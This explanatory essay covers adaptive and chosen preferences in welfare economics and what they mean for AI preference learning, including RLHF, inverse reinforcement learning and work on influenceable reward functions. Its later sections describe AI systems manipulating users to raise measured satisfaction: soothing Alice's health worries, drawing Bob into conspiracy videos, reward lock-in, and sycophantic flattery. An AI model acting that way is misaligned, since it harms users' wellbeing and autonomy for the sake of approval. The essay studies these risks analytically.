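A complete ranking of this kind also requires that a person with a given budget end up buying the same things in the long run, whatever her tastes were at the start. This is a demanding condition, because people with the same income often settle into quite different habits. Albert and Hahnel report that Robert Pollak and Ahmad El-Safty showed von Weizsäcker's original 1971 result held only in a narrow class of cases. Von Weizsäcker also notes that his 2005 proof doesn't carry over directly to goods that come only in whole units. This matters for the town, which can't build a small fraction of a hypermarket to test whether people like it.

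To use the ranking, he also assumes that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even if they know that their preferences will change. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Vanberg doubts this for alcohol and tobacco. If we replace the three curries with one glass, three glasses and a bottle of wine a night, the table could describe somebody becoming an alcoholic. She may welcome each increase, but few people would choose the whole sequence in advance.

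Vanberg also worries that a planner who had the ranking might force the woman to eat hot curry straight away if it is truly better for her, as some parents force a child to practise the piano. Von Weizsäcker says he values freedom of choice. Vanberg replies that someone who values it can let people choose without knowing which option is truly better, so it doesn't matter whether their preferences are adaptive.

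### Choosing what to care about

So far, people's circumstances have changed their tastes. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, suppose that people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. Imagine a scale from 0, for someone who cares only about her career, to 1, for someone who cares only about her family. In one of their calculations, a person at α chooses a new position α′ to maximise

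(1 − λ) U(α′, z(α′)) + λ U(α, z(α′))

where z(α′) is what she would do if she held the new worldview. She judges that action partly by the worldview she would then have and partly by the one she has now, and λ is the weight on the present one. How she divides the weight depends on a trait that Bernheim and colleagues call mindset flexibility.

The solution to this calculation is always an extreme. She moves to 0 if she starts below a certain point on the scale and to 1 if she starts above it. Two women who start with almost the same outlook, but on opposite sides of that point, will end up caring about opposite things. An employer who could nudge one of them across the point beforehand could therefore determine what she came to care about, even though she chose her new worldview herself. The theory helps to explain how people come to be content with different lives, but it doesn't show which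 of the two women is better off.

### Policies that change a whole society

Small policies leave plenty of people unaffected whom a planner can ask for their opinion, but large ones may not. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) deals with endogenous preferences in assessing the large-scale interventions that concern environmental economists. Suppose a government plans to replace most driving with trains. The average household today would pay £400 a year to keep driving, but people who grew up with the trains would pay £200 a year to keep them. The plan would therefore pass only if the government judged it by future tastes rather than present ones.

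The government may not need to decide whose tastes count. If the plan also prevents £500 of flood damage per household each year, it passes under either set of tastes. If it prevents only £300, the result again depends on which tastes the government uses. A government that relies on future tastes could also excuse almost any environmental loss, because children who have never seen a river full of fish may not miss it.

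### Judging how the change came about

Another approach is to judge how people's preferences changed rather than what they ended up wanting. A person who takes a course in opera knows that it is meant to change her taste, can leave at any time, and can still listen to pop songs. The fox who decided the grapes were sour didn't know that his preferences were changing and had no way to get the grapes. A planner can object to how the fox's preferences changed without claiming to know whether grapes are good for him.

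This approach has an advantage over asking people whether they are satisfied. A company that hides its product's addictiveness can make its customers want the product, but their wanting it doesn't make the company honest. If someone secretly created a want, the planner can also refuse to count its satisfaction in their favour, whether they run a shop or an AI system that influences its users.

But somebody has to decide which processes are acceptable. If the planner leaves this to the people whose preferences changed, their judgment may be a product of the process they are judging. A man raised to obey his elders may learn how he came to value obedience and still approve of his upbringing, because it taught him to value obedience. The planner can check some facts without relying on his opinion, such as whether his teachers lied to him or let him meet people who lived differently. But she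 still has to judge whether those facts matter, and he may disagree with her.

A fair process doesn't always settle what to do, either. Suppose the hypermarket company publishes honest plans, the town debates them for a year, and nobody is deceived. The residents could come to like the hypermarket or go on liking their small shops, and either preference would have formed fairly. The council could avoid the hypermarket's influence by following a vote the residents take beforehand, but a lifetime of using small shops has shaped those residents' tastes too.

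## What follows for machines that learn what people value?

The cafeteria director might ask an AI system to work out what Joe likes. Such systems usually represent a person's wishes as a reward function, which, like a utility function, gives each outcome a numerical score. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes what someone does and looks for the reward function that best explains it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare a chatbot's answers and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly.

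Most of these methods allow for mistakes by assuming that people choose with some random error. Tan and colleagues describe the most widely used model, called Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is its expected utility to her, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always chooses the best option. Suppose β is 1 and Joe takes cake on 60 days and fruit on 40. The system will estimate that cake is worth ln(60/40), or about 0.41, more to him than fruit. As with the ranking that best fits his choices, this gap only reflects how often the director put each food in front. The model also can't distinguish a mild preference from a strong one that Joe follows carelessly, because a gap of 4.1 with β at 0.1 fits the same data.

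Tan and colleagues object that this approach assumes fixed, coherent preferences that don't depend on other people, despite the evidence on framing and changing tastes.

### Opposite wishes, same behaviour

Developers could try to learn Joe's errors along with his wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R and a decision procedure p that turns wishes into actions. An explanation fits if p(R) equals the observed behaviour. Two explanations of why Joe takes the cake are:

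| What Joe wants | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | He takes what he wants most | Takes cake |
| Anything but cake | He takes what he wants least | Takes cake |

Any reward function fits any behaviour if the decision procedure is strange enough. For example, Joe might want nothing at all and take cake by reflex. Watching him for longer doesn't help, because the problem remains even if the system can already predict everything he does, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

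When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The explanation in the second row of the table needs only a little more code than the one in the first, because the extra code just reverses both the wishes and the procedure. Some of the shortest programs produce absurd explanations, such as that Joe wants exactly what he does. A sensible explanation has to include how strongly a display affects him and for which foods, so its program is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim informally and call it a conjecture.

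Machines may still be able to learn what people want despite this result. People guess one another's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation. For example, a system could assume that people seldom do the opposite of what they want, which rules out the second row. But this assumption doesn't determine how much of Joe's choice is error, and if the critics of the inner rational agent are right, he may have no settled wish for the system to find.

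### Building in the mistakes

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had already tried adding assumptions about particular mistakes. Their program infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting together. In one example, a woman takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. The program can conclude that she prefers the café but didn't foresee the temptation. In another, someone chooses doughnuts two times out of three, and the program still gives a 59 per cent probability that the person prefers the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts.

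The researchers also showed 120 people evidence that the walker liked the café, then asked them to explain walks like these. They too gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. So the program reasons somewhat as people do, but it defines a preference as what the walker wants before discounting, which favors the self who plans in advance.

The program can also detect only the biases that its designers put in. Rohin Shah and colleagues suggested in 2019 that systems could learn both people's biases and their preferences from data. Tan and colleagues reply that a system still needs to start with some limit on the kinds of errors it assumes people make.

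In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that when people discount hyperbolically, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward function to determine the best way to act on it.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a system that sees what a user chooses but not how the choices turn out. In their model, the user learns from experience which option is best but may misperceive the results. Her perceived chance of a good result is

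ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

where μ is the real chance, u is the probability that she recognises a good result as good, and v is the probability that she mistakes a bad one for good. Suppose a restaurant serves good meals 80 per cent of the time, and she notices only half of them. She will act exactly like an unbiased diner whose restaurant serves good meals 40 per cent of the time. No method that sees only her choices can tell the two diners apart better than guessing.

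Biechy and colleagues found a way to detect confirmation bias, in which someone discounts bad results from an option she already believes in. The system arranges a series of bad meals at a restaurant the diner believes is good. An unbiased diner stops going, while a biased one keeps going back. The test doesn't work for a diner who fails to recognise half of her good meals, because she recognises bad ones perfectly well. A company would also need a good justification for deliberately giving people bad meals to test them for bias.

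A milder approach is to give less weight to judgements that look biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) rejects the assumption that the rationality parameter, β, is the same for all human feedback. In its experiments, the correction improved reward learning even when bias was detected imperfectly. The paper also acknowledges that letting a language model decide what is true, despite what people have explicitly said, risks paternalism.

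### Changing one's mind or getting tired

Even careful people sometimes give different answers to the same question. In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life each patient would gain, their number of dependent children and their past violent crimes. Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over about two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, in varying layouts. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

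On average, participants went against their own most common answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when each patient had several features in their favour. The people who dropped out may have been less careful, so the full group could have been less consistent.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict the answers. They compared 153 people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable with 147 people who were stable on both measures. Models trained on one person's answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers, although that model predicted individuals less well overall. Some of this error is unavoidable because nobody can reliably predict random answers. But the personal models for the unstable group also tended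 to get worse as time passed after training, which suggests that some of these people's decision rules were changing.

Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer features as the study went on. Suppose a woman weighs all eight features in the first session and only years of life gained in the last. She may have thought it over and decided that nothing else should count, in which case a system should follow her later answers. If she was tired, her earlier answers are the better guide. If her answers vary at random, the system should average them, and if she hasn't yet formed a view, it should keep asking. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are often not enough to distinguish these cases, and suggest asking people for their reasons.

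People's general wishes about AI may be steadier. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people what they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI model should behave, and 488 (92 per cent) agreed that the description still represented their preferences. However, it is easy to approve of one's own earlier words, and someone can still want an honest assistant after changing her mind about which of its answers is best.

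### When the system changes the person

An assistant that talks to someone every day may affect what that person wants as well as learn it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore her earlier request and order fast food.

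The assistant has to follow one of these instructions, but Carroll and colleagues describe a further problem. Suppose developers train it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well does. The assistant soothes her, and she goes on eating badly and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

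To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each time t, the world is in some state s<sub>t</sub> and the system takes an action a<sub>t</sub>. They add θ<sub>t</sub>, which covers everything about the person that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule for what happens next is

T(s<sub>t+1</sub>, θ<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)

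The transition function gives the probability of each new state of the world and of the person, θ, given their present states and the system's action. The reward function R<sub>θ</sub> depends on θ, so Alice may score the same meal differently before and after the assistant reassures her. Developers have to choose which θ to use when evaluating each step.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy videos. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100. Suppose showing him nothing scores 0. If the system scores each video by Bob's rating at the time, ten videos score −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so it does best by showing them all. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to this objective, since each click reflects what the user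 wants when he clicks.

If the system uses Bob's initial ratings throughout, showing him ten videos scores −1,000, so it shows none. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when developers learned his ratings, the same objective rewards the system for keeping him one. If he later lost interest, the system would score highest by drawing him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It can occur when developers learn a reward function once and then train a system to maximise it over a long period.

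Chatbots are usually trained on judgments people make after reading an answer, so a system can win approval by flattering or misleading them. These comparisons between training methods and objectives rely on simplifications, and they show only what training rewards, which may differ from what a particular trained system does.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers might choose, and find a problem with each.

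| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, looking back | Rewards any influence that wins her approval |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in her preferences or make her miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had over time without the system | Gives up on helping her preferences improve further, and can still influence her badly |
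| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Can still reward influence that works at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose them |
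| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

A system that uses a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this by adapting Parfit's example of the would-be poet, a man whose greatest ambition is to write poetry but who would come to hate the life of a poet. A system that uses his initial evaluation pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

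Looking only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A short-sighted system will use a misleading headline to win a click, even though the headline later loses the reader's trust. A far-sighted system may avoid that headline, but it also has time to influence people more slowly and benefit from doing so.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It allows a policy only if the policy ranks at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it chooses one for which any alternative that is better under some of those sets is worse under others. This is close to the multi-self Pareto rule, with doing nothing as the default, and it has the same weakness. Bob's two sets of preferences conflict over the videos, so the system can't show them. If his ratings followed the same pattern for a language course that he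 would hate at first and come to love, the system would have to withhold that too.

Most people would object to the videos but might welcome the course, though the mathematics is identical, so the numbers alone can't identify harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows all of Bob's possible reward functions and how they change, so their problem would remain even if someone solved the one Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

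### Assistants and the wish for human company

Experiments have found that ordinary conversations with chatbots can shift what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with a human or an AI. In two experiments, they then randomly assigned each person a human or AI partner for five minutes of text messages. The human partner was another participant, who had the same instructions as the AI to be supportive and empathetic.

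The analysis of these conversations covered 944 people. Participants rated the AI's support as better than the human's only if they had chosen an AI. Yet talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whether or not they had wanted one at first. In another study, with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans only when the conversations turned personal.

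Some of this shift may be learning, since a person who expected a chatbot to be useless could discover that it helped. The first experiments also compared the AI with a stranger, so they don't show that people came to prefer an AI to their friends. But the shift matters even if nobody trained the assistants to produce it. People who get used to confiding in an AI may spend less time with others, and then have fewer people to turn to if they change their minds.

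The assistant's manner may matter too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports the effect named in its title for assistants that flatter and agree with their users. A company that measured only how much people liked their assistant could miss this effect, since they might like it partly because it makes other people seem like hard work.

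### Three ways to help Alice

Developers could try to work out and serve Alice's latent preferences. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) calls such preferences ideal, and connects preference-based alignment methods to preference satisfaction as a standard of welfare. Carroll and colleagues classify this approach as a privileged reward, a category in which they include Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The approach works if Alice has given up on healthy food because she misread a test result. If she knows the facts and no longer minds the risk, developers have to decide whether the earlier or the later Alice is reasoning well.

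Tan and colleagues would instead hold each system to standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. Tan and colleagues call this approach contractualist, which links it to the contractarian tradition. For Alice, the agreed standard might be that an assistant must keep to a restriction she has set until she gives a day's notice, and must never talk her out of her worries to make her easier to satisfy. Developers could apply this standard without discovering her true preference.

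Li adds an example from hospitals, where nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and doctors on accurate diagnosis. Averaging their preferences could hide what each role requires. But agreement is hard to organise, and Li warns that groups with fewer resources to take part may get worse results. Participants' views may also depend on how the question is framed, or on what their own AI assistants have taught them to expect.

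An assistant could also protect Alice's range of options instead of predicting which she will want. "Empowerment" is a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005, and Yuqing Du and colleagues used it in 2020 to train assistants that help people without inferring their goals. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, a person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations she can reach in a given number of steps. If Alice can reach 8 situations, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the assistant unlocks a door that lets her reach 8 more, it rises to log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

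This score doesn't depend on what Alice wants, so the assistant gains nothing directly by making her easier to please. But counting situations gives eight brands of crisps the same weight as eight careers, unless someone decides which differences matter. Sugden's opportunity criterion avoids this because it compares two sets of options only when one contains the other. Empowerment is also the wrong goal for Alice's original request. She asked the assistant to refuse her fast food, and an assistant that only tried to increase her options would have no reason to refuse.

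In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) therefore make empowerment only one of several aims. They want developers to govern how a system affects people's preferences over time, including whether people endorse the changes on reflection. They also propose limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both at each step and in total. Developers would measure the shift against how those preferences would have developed under some baseline system.

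Such limits could slow an assistant that was soothing Alice's worries a little more each week. But somebody has to choose the baseline, and Alice might have lost interest in healthy food without any assistant. The limits would also apply to changes she would welcome, so an assistant helping her overcome a fear of doctors might have to stop halfway.
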